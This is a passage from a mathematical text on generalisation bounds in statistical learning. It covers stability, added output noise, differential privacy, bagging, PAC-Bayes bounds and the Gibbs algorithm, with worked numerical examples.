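The mean gap of the noisy classifier is thus at most 0.008. Bousquet and Elisseeff's 2002 bound, applied to the mean loss, gives a much weaker guarantee of 0.82 for 99% of samples.

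The loss of accuracy depends on how many points lie near the cut-off. If new numbers are uniform on [0, 1], the noise changes a label with probability σ√(2/π), the mean size of the noise, which is 4% for σ = 0.05. The product of this probability and γ is c_A/π for any small σ, so halving the probability doubles γ. Their sum is smallest at σ = 0.022, where each is about 0.018, and this minimum shrinks like 1/√n. Cut-offs on a line have VC dimension 1, so uniform convergence would also give a bound for this example. The noise argument depends only on c_A, so it would work equally well for a far richer family of models.

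### Parameters that jump

The earlier majority vote over 10,001 yes-or-no labels is a harder case. Its single parameter is +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", and the parameter's sign is the prediction. When the vote is nearly tied, changing one label can flip the parameter, so c_A = 2 however large the sample is.

Reaching γ = 0.01 requires noise with 2Φ(1/σ) − 1 = 0.01, which gives σ ≈ 80. The noisy parameter then has the same sign as A(S) with probability 0.505, even if all 10,001 labels agree. At any noise level the sign flips with probability (1 − γ)/2, so the predictor becomes stable only when its sign is nearly independent of the data. Rescaling the outputs to ±0.01 does not help, because the required noise and the outputs shrink by the same factor.

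| Output | σ | γ for the 0-1 loss | Predictions that the noise changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off, c_A = 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.080 | 0.4% |
| Cut-off, c_A = 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.008 | 4% |
| ±1, c_A = 2 | 1 | 0.68 | 16% |
| ±1, c_A = 2 | 10 | 0.080 | 46% |
| ±1, c_A = 2 | 80 | 0.010 | 49.5% |

Noise reduces accuracy far less if it is added before the jump. An algorithm can code the labels as +1 and −1, add noise to their mean, and then take the sign. One label moves the mean by at most 0.0002, so σ = 0.008 is enough to bring the total variation distance down to 0.01. Taking the sign cannot increase that distance. Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, rely on this property, called closure under post-processing. Anything computed from a stable output, without going back to the data, is at least as stable. If 52% of the labels are "yes", their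 mean is 0.04, which is five standard deviations of the noise away from zero, so the sign is almost always right.

Adding noise to an intermediate quantity takes 10,000 times less noise than adding it to the final output, but it requires finding a quantity that changes little between neighbouring samples. In iterative training, the individual steps are the natural candidates, and a later section covers adding noise to them.

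### What the noise does to accuracy

Let ξ be the noise vector in d dimensions. Its mean is zero and its mean squared length is dσ². For an M-smooth loss,

ℓ(w + ξ, z) ≤ ℓ(w, z) + ⟨∇ℓ(w, z), ξ⟩ + (M/2)‖ξ‖².

The inner product averages to zero, so noise raises the mean loss by at most Mσ²d/2. For a G-Lipschitz loss, the increase is at most G times the mean length of ξ, which is at most Gσ√d.

Both penalties grow with d, but the stability bound does not. If M = 1, keeping the first penalty below 0.01 allows a σ of 0.14 for one parameter but only 0.00014 for a million. To reach γ = 0.01 at those noise levels, c_A must be at most 0.0035 for one parameter and 0.0000035 for a million.

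The factor d comes from assuming that the loss curves equally in all directions. For a quadratic loss, the noise increases the expected loss by exactly σ²/2 times the sum of the curvatures along d perpendicular directions. If a model has a million parameters but its loss curves in only 100 of these directions, only those 100 contribute to the increase.

For a linear classifier, the effect of the noise on a score need not grow with the dimension d. If a feature vector has length at most 1, the noise changes its score by a normal variable with standard deviation at most σ. The earlier support vector machine with λ = 10 has c_A at most 0.00002 and scores between −0.1 and 0.1. With σ = 0.001, γ for the 0-1 loss is at most 0.008, so the mean error rate of the noisy classifier is within 0.008 of its mean training error rate. That training error rate can be low even though the hinge loss is at least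 0.9, because the 0-1 loss depends only on the sign of the score. A score of 0.05 is at least 50 standard deviations from zero, so the noise practically never changes its sign.

If the loss being studied is Lipschitz, γ ≤ G c_A holds without noise, so adding noise to control the mean gap only reduces accuracy. Noise is worth the reduced accuracy when the loss is discontinuous or when a theorem compares output distributions.

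Someone who knows roughly where A(S) lies can remove part of the error that the noise adds. Balle and Wang collect classical results on how to do this. If the coordinates of A(S) are themselves normal with mean zero and variance s², multiplying the noisy vector by s²/(s² + σ²) reduces its mean squared error from dσ² to dσ²s²/(s² + σ²). This is post-processing, so it does not reduce stability. It cannot recover the ±1 output at σ = 80, because the best estimate is close to zero whichever sign was correct.

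### Less sensitivity or more noise

The bound depends on c_A/σ, so it can also be tightened by using an algorithm with a smaller c_A instead of adding more noise. In *Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation*, Chakraborty, Luo and Barber (2026) calculate how much accuracy this loses when estimating a mean from n numbers between −r and r. The sample mean has sensitivity c_A = 2r/n. They prove that any estimator with a smaller sensitivity β has, for some distribution, a mean squared error of at least (1 − nβ/(2r))²r². Halving the sensitivity therefore raises the worst-case error from about r²/n to at least r²/4. They measure sensitivity by the distance between two outputs with the same random seed, so adding noise does not change it.

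Keeping the sample mean and adding noise increases the error much less. With n = 10,000, σ = 0.008r gives a total variation distance of 0.01. The noise adds 0.000064r² to the mean squared error, compared with up to 0.0001r² from sampling.

This comparison relies on bounded data. If we know only that the mean of the squared numbers is at most r², a single extreme value can move the sample mean arbitrarily far, and no amount of noise is enough. Setting all values beyond ±11r to zero makes c_A = 22r/n but introduces a bias of up to r/11. At n = 10,000, a total variation distance of 0.01 now requires σ = 0.088r, and bias and noise together can add 0.016r² to the squared error, 160 times the sampling error. Chakraborty and colleagues show that such truncation gives the best possible worst-case error for a given sensitivity, up to a constant factor.

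### Differential privacy

Computer scientists add the same noise to protect the people whose records make up a dataset. A randomised algorithm is (ε, τ)-differentially private if, for all neighbouring samples and every event E,

Q_S(E) ≤ e^ε Q_S′(E) + τ.

Papers on privacy write δ for τ, but here δ already stands for the failure probability. When ε = 0, the condition requires only that the total variation distance be at most τ. A moderately small distance does not ensure privacy, because an algorithm that publishes the whole dataset with probability 1%, and otherwise publishes nothing, has a total variation distance of only 0.01. Practitioners therefore make τ tiny and allow a positive ε.

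The Gaussian mechanism adds noise to a computed vector to meet this condition. For ε and τ between 0 and 1, the classical choice is σ = c_A√(2 ln(1.25/τ))/ε. For ε = 0.5 and τ = 10⁻⁵ this is 9.7c_A. Balle and Wang replaced the formula with an exact condition,

Φ(c_A/(2σ) − εσ/c_A) − e^ε Φ(−c_A/(2σ) − εσ/c_A) ≤ τ,

which one solves numerically. In the example it lowers σ to 7.0c_A. At ε = 0 the left-hand side becomes the total variation formula above.

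The proof that privacy limits the gap is a variant of the exchange argument. Bassily and colleagues give it for quantities in [0, 1]. Let w be a draw from Q_S and w⁽ⁱ⁾ a draw from Q for the sample S⁽ⁱ⁾, in which a fresh example replaces zᵢ. For w⁽ⁱ⁾ the old example zᵢ is a new test point, so E ℓ(w⁽ⁱ⁾, zᵢ) = E R(w). For every level y, privacy gives

P(ℓ(w⁽ⁱ⁾, zᵢ) > y) ≤ e^ε P(ℓ(w, zᵢ) > y) + τ.

Integrating over y from 0 to 1 turns the probabilities into mean losses, and averaging over i yields

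E R(w) ≤ e^ε E R_S(w) + τ.

The mean gap is therefore at most e^ε − 1 + τ. The inequality itself is stronger when the training error is low. With σ = 7.0c_A and a mean training error of 0.01, it bounds the mean expected error by 0.0165, while the total variation argument gives a bound of 0.067.

For a guarantee that does not depend on the training error, using privacy requires more noise than using total variation. Limiting the mean gap to 0.01 requires σ = 40c_A using total variation, but about σ = 245c_A using privacy with τ = 10⁻⁵, even with exact calibration.

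Privacy also gives single-draw bounds, for which a small total variation distance is not enough. Bassily and colleagues show this with an algorithm that splits the sample into ten blocks and publishes each block with probability 0.01. The resulting classifier is right on the published points and wrong everywhere else. Replacing one example changes the output distribution by at most 0.01 in total variation. But the algorithm publishes at least one block with probability almost 10%, and the training error is then at least 0.1 below the expected error of 1.

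Under (ε, τ)-privacy with ε < 1/3, τ < ε/4 and n ≥ ln(4ε/τ)/ε², Bassily and colleagues prove that the gap of a single draw is below 18ε, except with probability τ/ε. For n = 10,000 and 99% confidence, the smallest permitted ε is about 0.0245. This bounds the gap by about 0.44 and requires σ ≈ 170c_A under the classical formula. Their proof introduced the technique of imagining many runs, which Feldman and Vondrák later adapted to uniform stability.

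### Repeated analysis of one dataset

Scientists often choose their next analysis after seeing the results of earlier ones on the same data. A simple model of this is an analyst who asks for the means of k functions with values in [0, 1], choosing each function after seeing all previous answers. If the analyst had fixed the functions in advance, the averages over a sample of size n would all be accurate to order √(ln k/n).

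When the analyst chooses queries adaptively, the error can reach order √(k/n). For example, the analyst can ask how each of many random features correlates with a label, then combine the features, giving each the sign of its sample correlation. The chance correlations add up, so the combination appears to predict the label although it has no predictive value.

Dwork and co-workers showed that adding independent Gaussian noise to every answer reduces the error caused by adaptive questions. Feldman and Steinke (2017) report in *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* that this result and later refinements bring the error down to order √(√k ln k/n). With n = 10,000, k = 2,500 and constants of 1, the error is 0.03 for functions fixed in advance, 0.5 for adaptive questions without noise and 0.2 with noise. One of the refinements, by Bassily and colleagues, reduced the number of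 examples needed for accuracy α from order √k/α^2.5 to √k/α², up to logarithms.

The √k comes from adding KL divergences before converting to total variation distance. Replacing one example moves each sample average by at most 1/n, so the KL divergences of the k successive answers add up to at most k/(2n²σ²), even when the questions depend on earlier answers. Pinsker's inequality then bounds the total variation distance by √k/(2nσ). More noise lowers this distance but adds an error of order σ to every answer. The distance and the error balance when σ is of order k^(1/4)/√n, about 0.07 in the example. Adding total variation distances instead would give a factor of k, and the advantage over unperturbed answers would disappear.

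A privacy guarantee must hold when an example is replaced by any possible value, so the noise has to match the full range of the function. This is more noise than needed for a function that is 1 on 1% of the population and 0 elsewhere, since its standard deviation is only 0.1. Feldman and Steinke instead scale the noise to the standard deviation in the sample, with a minimum level. The error then shrinks in proportion to the standard deviation, down to a floor of order √(k ln k)/n. To prove this, they average the KL divergence over the removed example rather than taking the worst case. They bound the expected largest error but give no bound in ln(1/δ).

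### Averaging over resampled data

Calibrating output noise requires a proved value of c_A. Complicated algorithms may not have one, and Barber and Samworth (2026), in *Algorithmic stability via ensembling*, recall that no experiment can certify stability when data are limited. Bagging, which Leo Breiman proposed in 1996, avoids the problem. It trains the same algorithm on many random subsets of the data, called bags, and averages the predictions.

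Soloff, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, prove a guarantee for every base algorithm with predictions in [0, 1]. Let each bag contain a fraction p of the n examples, let f(x) be the average prediction over all possible bags, and let f₋ᵢ(x) be the same average after deleting example i. In the mean-square form that Barber and Samworth use, the result is

(1/n) Σᵢ (f(x) − f₋ᵢ(x))² ≤ p/(4(n − 1)(1 − p)),

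for every dataset and every test point x. With 1,000 examples and bags of half the data, the root mean square change is at most 0.016.

Deleting example i leaves exactly the bags that did not contain it, so the change in the average is the covariance between a bag's prediction and the presence of example i, divided by 1 − p. A prediction in [0, 1] has variance at most 1/4, and whether a bag contains one example is almost uncorrelated with whether it contains another, so the prediction cannot covary strongly with the presence of many examples. Soloff and colleagues construct a base algorithm for which the bound is tight up to a factor of about π.

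The guarantee assumes an average over all bags. With B random bags, the theorem adds √((2/B) ln(4/κ)) to the allowed change in a prediction and κ to the probability of exceeding it. For κ = 0.01, the added change is 0.11 with 1,000 bags, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about 120,000 bags. Fewer may be enough in practice. In a simulation with 500 examples and 200 features, bagging visibly reduced the effect of deleting one example on the predictions of logistic regression.

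Bagging works well for the majority vote, where output noise failed. Near a tie among 10,001 labels, the winner varies from bag to bag. Changing one label affects only the bags that contain it and have a majority of one. If each bag holds half the data, the change shifts the share of bags that vote "yes" by about 0.008. If 52% of all labels are "yes", almost every bag votes "yes", so the predictor keeps its accuracy.

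### Why privacy gives looser stability bounds

Barber and Samworth generalise the bagging result to any random distortion of the data, including added noise, and to any random perturbation against which one wants stability. For a given distortion and perturbation, their bound is the largest mean squared change that the perturbation can cause in any single function with values in [0, 1], after averaging the function over the distortion.

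A privacy argument bounds the change in an algorithm's output by the total variation distance between the distorted datasets. This bound is looser than the direct one because it allows a different worst-case function for each possible perturbation, whereas an actual algorithm is one function that has to handle all of them. For bagging with half of 1,000 examples, the total variation distance is p = 0.5, so the privacy argument limits the mean squared change to 0.25, while the direct bound limits it to 0.00025. The difference is similar for noisy data. If an algorithm averages its output over normal noise with σ = 2 on each of 1,000 numbers in [−1, 1], and someone corrupts one number at random, the mean squared change is at most 0.00043 by the direct bound and 0.16 by total variation.

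These figures measure how much the prediction at a fixed point changes when a random example changes. They do not bound the generalisation gap, which depends on how much an example affects the prediction at its own input. One example is the nearest-neighbour rule, bagged with half the data in each bag, on distinct inputs with coin-flip labels. The loss is the distance between the average vote and the label. At a training input, half the bags contain the example and reproduce its label, and the other half are right half the time on average, so the mean loss is 0.25. On new examples it is 0.5. The gap is therefore 0.25 for every n, although the average effect of deleting an example vanishes as n grows.

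Soloff and colleagues make the same point with an algorithm that predicts 1 at the points it has seen and 0 elsewhere. Deleting a point changes the bagged prediction at that point by p, the largest change possible for any base algorithm. Replacing an example also changes a bagged prediction by at most p, so for this loss the mean gap is at most p. The mean gap in the nearest-neighbour example is p/2, so the cruder total variation bound is of the right order. Guaranteeing a mean gap of at most 0.01 this way for an arbitrary base algorithm limits each bag to 1% of the data.

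## PAC-Bayes bounds for Gaussian-randomised outputs

PAC-Bayes bounds compare the noisy output with a single reference distribution, usually called the prior, whereas the total variation argument compares the noisy outputs from two neighbouring samples. PAC-Bayes bounds give high-probability guarantees without requiring a bound on γ first. We assume L = 1 below, since dividing the loss by L reduces any other range to this case.

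### The PAC-Bayes theorem

Let P be the reference distribution over parameter vectors. For any other distribution Q, let R(Q) and R_S(Q) be the means of R(w) and R_S(w) when w is a draw from Q. The theorem measures the distance between these two error rates by the KL divergence between two coin flips,

kl(q‖r) = q ln(q/r) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − r)).

If P is fixed before anyone draws the sample, then with probability at least 1 − δ every distribution Q satisfies

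kl(R_S(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln((n + 1)/δ)]/n.

Rivasplata and colleagues trace this form to work by Matthias Seeger in 2002. Because it holds for all Q simultaneously, a user may choose Q after seeing the data. The user can compute R_S(Q) and then solve numerically for the largest R(Q) that the inequality allows. Pinsker's inequality gives a simpler but weaker form,

R(Q) − R_S(Q) ≤ √([KL(Q‖P) + ln((n + 1)/δ)]/(2n)).

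For n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and a KL divergence of zero, this is 0.025. The original form is much tighter at low training error. If R_S(Q) = 0, it bounds R(Q) by 0.0012.

The proof has three steps. First, for any function F of the parameters and the sample,

E_Q F(w, S) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P exp F(w, S),

which follows from Jensen's inequality applied to F minus the log-ratio of the densities of Q and P. The last term does not involve Q, and this is why the theorem covers every Q at once. Second, by Markov's inequality, E_P exp F(w, S) exceeds its mean over samples by a factor of more than 1/δ with probability at most δ.

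The third step bounds that mean for F = n·kl(R_S(w)‖R(w)). Because P is fixed, we can hold w constant and average over samples first. Under the 0-1 loss, the number of training errors has a binomial distribution. Multiplying the probability of k errors by exp F gives the probability of k errors for a model whose error rate is k/n. This probability is at most 1, and k takes n + 1 values, so the mean is at most n + 1. Convexity extends the result to all losses in [0, 1] and lets kl(R_S(Q)‖R(Q)) replace the mean of kl(R_S(w)‖R(w)) over Q.

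The third step fails if P depends on the sample. If it held, one could set P = Q, which makes the KL divergence zero, and every algorithm would have a gap of at most 0.025 in the example. But an algorithm that memorises coin-flip labels has a gap of 0.5, and exp F for its output is 2ⁿ, far above n + 1.

However, the reference distribution P may depend on the unknown data distribution. A user cannot compute such a P, but can still use the theorem with a proved bound on the KL divergence.

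### A reference centred on the expected output

Rivasplata and colleagues use this freedom, following an idea of Olivier Catoni. They centre the reference Gaussian on E A(S), the mean of the algorithm's output over all samples of size n. With covariance σ²I for both Gaussians,

KL(Q_S‖P) = ‖A(S) − E A(S)‖²/(2σ²).

The theorem requires only a bound on the distance between A(S) and E A(S), so E A(S) itself can be unknown. Centring the prior at E A(S) minimises the mean KL divergence, because the mean squared distance from a random vector to a fixed point is smallest when that point is the vector's mean.

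Parameter sensitivity bounds this distance. Suppose we reveal the training examples one at a time and update the expected output after each. Every update moves the expectation by at most c_A, and the n moves add up to A(S) − E A(S). Each move has mean zero given the earlier ones, so the cross terms vanish on average and the mean squared distance is at most n c_A². The mean distance is therefore at most √n·c_A. Replacing one example changes the distance by at most c_A, so McDiarmid's inequality shows that with probability at least 1 − δ

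‖A(S) − E A(S)‖ ≤ √n·c_A·(1 + √(½ ln(1/δ))).

For n = 10,000 and c_A = 0.002, replacing all the examples could in principle move the output by 20, but the output lies within 0.44 of its mean on 95% of samples.

Inserting this distance into the PAC-Bayes theorem gives, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

kl(R_S(Q_S)‖R(Q_S)) ≤ (c_A²/(2σ²))·(1 + √(½ ln(1/δ)))² + ln((n + 1)/δ)/n.

The failure probability is 2δ because the PAC-Bayes theorem and the distance bound can each fail with probability δ. Pinsker's inequality gives a stability term of order c_A/σ. The total variation bound on the mean gap has the same order, so moving from the mean to a single sample does not introduce the factor of √n that weakens the 2002 stability bound.

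The theorem also covers kernel methods with infinitely many parameters. Independent Gaussian noise with the same variance in every coordinate then almost surely has infinite norm, so the noisy vector lies outside the space that contains A(S). Rivasplata and colleagues show that predictions are still well defined, because the noise changes the score of an input with feature vector φ(x) by an infinite series that converges almost surely. The sum is normal with standard deviation σ‖φ(x)‖.

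### One draw of the noise

The result of Rivasplata and colleagues is an averaged bound. Maurer proves a single-draw bound for the same noise. Let V(A) be the mean of ‖A(S) − E A(S)‖² over samples. If 12n c_A² ≤ σ², then with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample and the draw w,

R(w) − R_S(w) ≤ √([3V(A)/σ² + ln(1/δ)]/n).

The proof bounds the mean of exp(λ(R(w) − R_S(w))) over samples and draws, for a constant λ > 0, and then applies Markov's inequality. Because w depends on S, Maurer rewrites the mean over Q_S as a mean over the fixed Gaussian centred on E A(S), weighting each w by the ratio of the two densities. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then separates the factor containing R(w) − R_S(w) from the density ratio. In that factor w no longer depends on S, so Hoeffding's argument applies. The ratio contributes a term that depends on the mean of exp(3‖A(S) − E A(S)‖²/σ²), which could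 be very large if A(S) were occasionally very far from its mean, but the condition on σ rules this out.

Because of the separation, the bound is √2 times Hoeffding's bound for a fixed model, even when the algorithm ignores its data (so V(A) = 0).

V(A) never exceeds n c_A² and can be far smaller, because c_A depends on the worst possible data and V(A) on the actual distribution. When the algorithm outputs the mean of n numbers in [0, 1] with variance 0.01, n c_A² is 1/n and V(A) is 0.01/n. Maurer presents this as an advantage on benign distributions, but it changes the bound little because the condition on σ already limits 3V(A)/σ² to at most 1/4. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound lies between 0.0173 and 0.0180 for every algorithm that meets the condition.

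The condition is stricter than the argument requires. The mean squared ratio of the two Gaussian densities is exactly exp(‖A(S) − E A(S)‖²/σ²), but Maurer's proof has an extra factor of 3 in the exponent. The theorem is still true because the proof uses the larger value only as an upper bound. With the exact value, 4n c_A² ≤ σ² is sufficient, and 3V(A)/σ² becomes V(A)/σ².

One can also avoid the condition altogether. Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2025), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, restate a single-draw version of the PAC-Bayes theorem in which the log-ratio of the densities at the drawn w replaces the KL divergence. For two Gaussians whose centres are a distance D apart, the log-ratio is

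D²/(2σ²) + (D/σ)·g,

where g is a standard normal variable. Combined with the distance bound of Rivasplata and colleagues, this gives a single-draw guarantee for every σ. For n = 10,000 and c_A = 0.002, the gap at 95% confidence is at most 0.016 with σ = 1 and 0.036 with σ = 0.1.

### References that depend on the sample

The bound on the exponential mean has a second use. In the proof of the PAC-Bayes theorem, P had to be fixed only so that the mean of exp F would be small. If a separate argument shows that this mean is small for a reference that does depend on the sample, the other two steps still work. Maurer does this for the Gaussian Q_S centred on the output of a stable algorithm. Under the same condition on σ and for n > 8, with probability at least 1 − δ every distribution Q satisfies

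E_Q kl(R_S(w)‖R(w)) ≤ [2KL(Q‖Q_S) + 6V(A)/σ² + ln(2√n) + 2 ln(1/δ)]/n.

This is consistent with the memorising algorithm example, because that algorithm's c_A is too large to meet the condition at any useful noise level.

Suppose a heavily penalised model has c_A = 0.002, and a second, less stable training run on the same 10,000 examples starts from that model and ends at a point of norm 20, a distance 2 from where it started. With σ = 1 and δ = 0.05, a reference centred at the origin gives a KL divergence of 200 and bounds the noisy final model's gap by 0.10. Centring the reference on the stable model instead reduces the KL divergence to 2 and the bound to 0.028. This bound does not require the second run to be stable. A common alternative is to train the centre of the reference on one part of the data and evaluate the bound on the rest, which requires no stability but leaves fewer examples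 for the bound.

### Noise with other densities

Maurer also proves a simpler theorem for algorithms whose output density changes little at every point. Suppose that replacing one example changes the logarithm of the density at w, before normalisation, by at most c for every w. Then with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample and the draw,

R(w) − R_S(w) ≤ c + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The proof compares Q_S with the geometric mean of the output densities over all samples. This mean has total mass at most 1, so it can be used in place of a reference distribution. Normalising the density at most doubles the change in its logarithm, and the exponential form of McDiarmid's inequality then completes the proof.

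Gaussian noise doesn't satisfy the assumption, because moving its centre by c_A changes the log-density at w by up to about c_A/σ² times the distance from w to the centre, and that distance has no upper limit. A density proportional to exp(−‖w − A(S)‖/σ) satisfies it with c = c_A/σ. For c_A = 0.002, σ = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.014, and σ doesn't have to meet any condition that depends on n.

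But at the same σ, noise with the second density is larger than Gaussian noise. In d dimensions, its standard deviation in each coordinate is σ√(d + 1), compared with σ for the Gaussian. With 20 parameters, keeping this standard deviation to 1 requires a σ of about 0.22, which raises the bound to 0.021. With a million parameters, it requires a σ of 0.001, and the bound is vacuous. The single-draw Gaussian bounds do not depend on d.

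All the theorems assume independent draws from one distribution and a loss in [0, 1]. The table lists each theorem's additional assumptions. In the table, k = 1 + √(½ ln(1/δ)), and averaged bounds are in their Pinsker form.

| Theorem | Assumption about the algorithm | Noise | Guarantee | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-Bayes, reference at the origin | none; uses the length of the learned vector | Gaussian, any σ | averaged, 1 − δ | √([‖A(S)‖²/(2σ²) + ln((n + 1)/δ)]/(2n)) |
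| Rivasplata and colleagues | a known bound on c_A | Gaussian, any σ | averaged, 1 − 2δ | √([n c_A² k²/(2σ²) + ln((n + 1)/δ)]/(2n)) |
| Maurer, Gaussian noise | a known bound on c_A, and on V(A) if available | Gaussian, 12n c_A² ≤ σ² | single-draw, 1 − δ | √([3V(A)/σ² + ln(1/δ)]/n) |
| Maurer, log-density | log-density changes by at most c everywhere | any that meets the assumption | single-draw, 1 − δ | c + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) |
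| Maurer, reference Q_S | a known bound on c_A for the algorithm that sets the reference | Gaussian reference, 12n c_A² ≤ σ²; any final distribution Q | averaged, 1 − δ | √([2KL(Q‖Q_S) + 6V(A)/σ² + ln(2√n) + 2 ln(1/δ)]/(2n)) |

In the first two theorems, σ must be fixed in advance, unless the user splits δ among the values tried. Linear classifiers with a reference at the origin are an exception. Dividing the weight vector by σ leaves every predicted label unchanged, so one reference with unit variance works for all σ.

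### A support vector machine with 10,000 examples

With n = 10,000, feature vectors of length 1 and a penalty of strength λ = 0.1, c_A ≤ 0.002. Let σ = 1 and δ = 0.05. In the theorem of Rivasplata and colleagues, the KL divergence is then at most 0.099 and the logarithm is 12.2, so the gap is at most 0.025 with 90% confidence, or 0.026 with 95% confidence. The condition of Maurer's Gaussian theorem also holds, since 12n c_A² is at most 0.48, and the theorem bounds the gap by 0.018.

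| Bound | Predictor | Loss | Confidence | Gap at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002 | learned vector, no noise | hinge loss clipped at 1 | 95% | 0.50 |
| The same, applied to the mean loss over noise | fresh noise for every prediction | 0-1 | 95% | 0.21 |
| Rivasplata and colleagues | fresh noise for every prediction | 0-1 | 90% | 0.025 |
| Maurer | one noisy vector, kept | 0-1 | 95% | 0.018 |

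The rows do not all concern the same predictor, so the fall from 0.50 to 0.018 does not prove a smaller gap for the original support vector machine. The second and third rows do share a predictor, and the improvement between them comes from the method of proof, since the 2002 bound multiplies γ ≈ 0.0008 by a factor of order √n.

The best available figure without noise is lower than 0.50. For linear predictors, the bound of Liu and colleagues gives 0.023 with c_A = 0.002 and 90% confidence, or 0.034 with the constants that Rivasplata and colleagues use to restate it. For general uniform stability, applying Markov's inequality to the moment bound of Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen gives about 0.60.

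A small gap is also of little use if the noise raises the training error. For a linear classifier, one can compute this effect exactly. If a training example has score s in favour of its correct label, the noisy classifier gets it wrong with probability Φ(−s/σ). The hinge loss is already zero at a score of 1, so minimising it does not favour higher scores. If every training example had a score of exactly 1, the original classifier would make no training errors, but the noisy one with σ = 1 would get 16% wrong on average.

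Less noise is better in this case. With σ = 0.1, a score of 1 is ten standard deviations from zero, so the noise almost never changes the label. The bound of Rivasplata and colleagues rises only to 0.033. Maurer's condition requires σ ≥ 0.69, where the error at a score of 1 is still about 7%. The weaker condition 4n c_A² ≤ σ² allows σ = 0.4, which reduces this error to 0.6%.

With such scores, adding noise offers no clear advantage over the bound of Liu and colleagues. It does when the hinge loss, which that bound starts from, is much larger than the error rate, as in the earlier example with λ = 10 and σ = 0.001. There c_A/σ is 0.02, the same as for λ = 0.1 and σ = 0.1, so the gap in the 0-1 loss is again at most 0.033.

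### Bounded outputs without stability

PAC-Bayes bounds do not need stability. If all outputs lie in a ball of radius B around the origin and the reference Gaussian is centred at the origin, the KL divergence is ‖A(S)‖²/(2σ²), which contributes at most B²/(2σ²n) after division by n. The corresponding stability term is about c_A²/(2σ²), ignoring a factor of k². Stability therefore improves the bound only when c_A is below roughly B/√n, or B/(2.2√n) when k² is included for δ = 0.05.

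For the support vector machine, the objective at the learned vector is no higher than at zero, where it equals 1. The vector's length is therefore at most √(2/λ), or 4.5 for λ = 0.1. With σ = 1, a reference at the origin bounds the gap by 0.033, slightly worse than the 0.025 from stability. Stability matters more when the noise is small. With σ = 0.1, the reference at the origin gives a bound of 0.22, while stability gives 0.033. By the same calculation, the stability bound loses its advantage when λ falls below about 10/n.

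The bound with the prior centred at the origin is also easier to use. The user inserts the length of the learned vector, which is often well below the limit, and needs no theorem about the training procedure.

The majority vote over 10,001 labels, which outputs +1 or −1, needs much less noise when the reference distribution is centred at the origin. With c_A = 2, Maurer's condition would require σ of about 693, and stabilising the vote through total variation took σ ≈ 80. With a reference at the origin, σ = 0.2 is enough, and this noise changes the sign of the output about three times in ten million. The KL divergence is then 12.5 and the bound on the gap is 0.035. How easily the output jumps between the two values does not matter, because both are close to the origin.

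With two candidate models, noise is unnecessary. If P gives each model probability 1/2, a point mass on the chosen model has a KL divergence of ln 2 from P, and the bound is 0.025. With N equally likely candidates the divergence is ln N, so counting models is a special case of PAC-Bayes, apart from the slightly larger logarithmic term.

### The Gibbs algorithm

Gaussian randomisation adds noise without regard to how well the neighbouring parameter vectors fit the data, whereas the Gibbs algorithm favours parameter vectors with low training error. It draws w from the distribution obtained by multiplying the density of a fixed distribution π by exp(−βR_S(w)) and normalising, where β ≥ 0 is called the inverse temperature. At β = 0 this distribution is π, and as β grows it concentrates on the parameters with the lowest training error. For β > 0, it minimises R_S(Q) + KL(Q‖π)/β over all distributions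 Q, an objective that resembles the right-hand side of a PAC-Bayes bound.

Replacing one example changes R_S(w) by at most 1/n and the log-density before normalisation by at most β/n. Maurer's log-density theorem therefore applies with c = β/n, and with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample and the draw

R(w) − R_S(w) ≤ β/n + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

For n = 10,000, β = 100 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.022. An earlier bound that Maurer cites for comparison gives 0.10. If the drawn model makes no training errors, a variant that uses the training error limits its expected error to 0.002.

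One can combine the Gibbs algorithm with output noise by multiplying exp(−‖w − A(S)‖/σ) by exp(−βR_S(w)), which favours vectors near A(S) that also fit the data. The log-densities add, so the theorem applies with c = c_A/σ + β/n.

The bound is useful only when β is well below n, which may be too small for the Gibbs algorithm to fit the data. If the training error is quadratic around its minimum in d directions and π is nearly flat there, the algorithm's mean training error exceeds the minimum by d/(2β). With 20 such directions, β = 1,000 gives an excess of 0.01. With a million directions, the same excess requires β = 50 million, which makes the bound vacuous for n = 10,000. *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures* (2025) makes a similar point about neural networks, for which an inverse temperature low enough to guarantee a gap of 0.01 would leave a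 very large training error.

The β/n bound cannot do better at large β, because it holds for every data distribution, including one with random labels. Maurer and colleagues replace it with a bound that depends on the data. If the drawn w has zero training error, the logarithm of its density relative to π equals the area under the curve of the Gibbs algorithm's mean training error, plotted against the inverse temperature from 0 to β. Call this area a. With probability at least 1 − δ, such a w satisfies

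R(w) ≤ 2[a + ln(2√n/δ)]/n.

Suppose that models with total probability p = 10⁻¹⁰⁰ under π fit all 10,000 examples and the rest have a training error of 1/2. The algorithm puts most of its probability on the models that fit once β exceeds 2 ln(1/p), or about 460. Beyond that, the mean training error is close to zero, so the area hardly grows and never exceeds ln(1/p), or about 230. For δ = 0.05, the expected error is at most 0.048 however large β becomes, whereas the β/n bound is vacuous at β = 10,000.

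If the labels are coin flips, any fixed model fits all n of them with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so on average the models that fit make up a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of π. For β far above n, the area is then typically about n ln 2 or more and the bound exceeds 1, as a valid bound should when the sample carries no information about new labels. The bound is hard to use in practice because a user has to estimate training errors at a range of temperatures, and sampling exactly from the Gibbs distribution is usually impossible.

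### Randomness inside the algorithm

London (2017) combined PAC-Bayes and stability earlier, in *A PAC-Bayesian Analysis of Randomized Learning with Application to Stochastic Gradient Descent*, by placing both distributions on the algorithm's random seed instead of adding noise to its output. The seed could be, for instance, the order in which SGD visits its examples. P might pick examples uniformly, and Q might favour those that the current model gets wrong. The bound holds for every Q, including one that adapts to the data, but it loosens as KL(Q‖P) grows.

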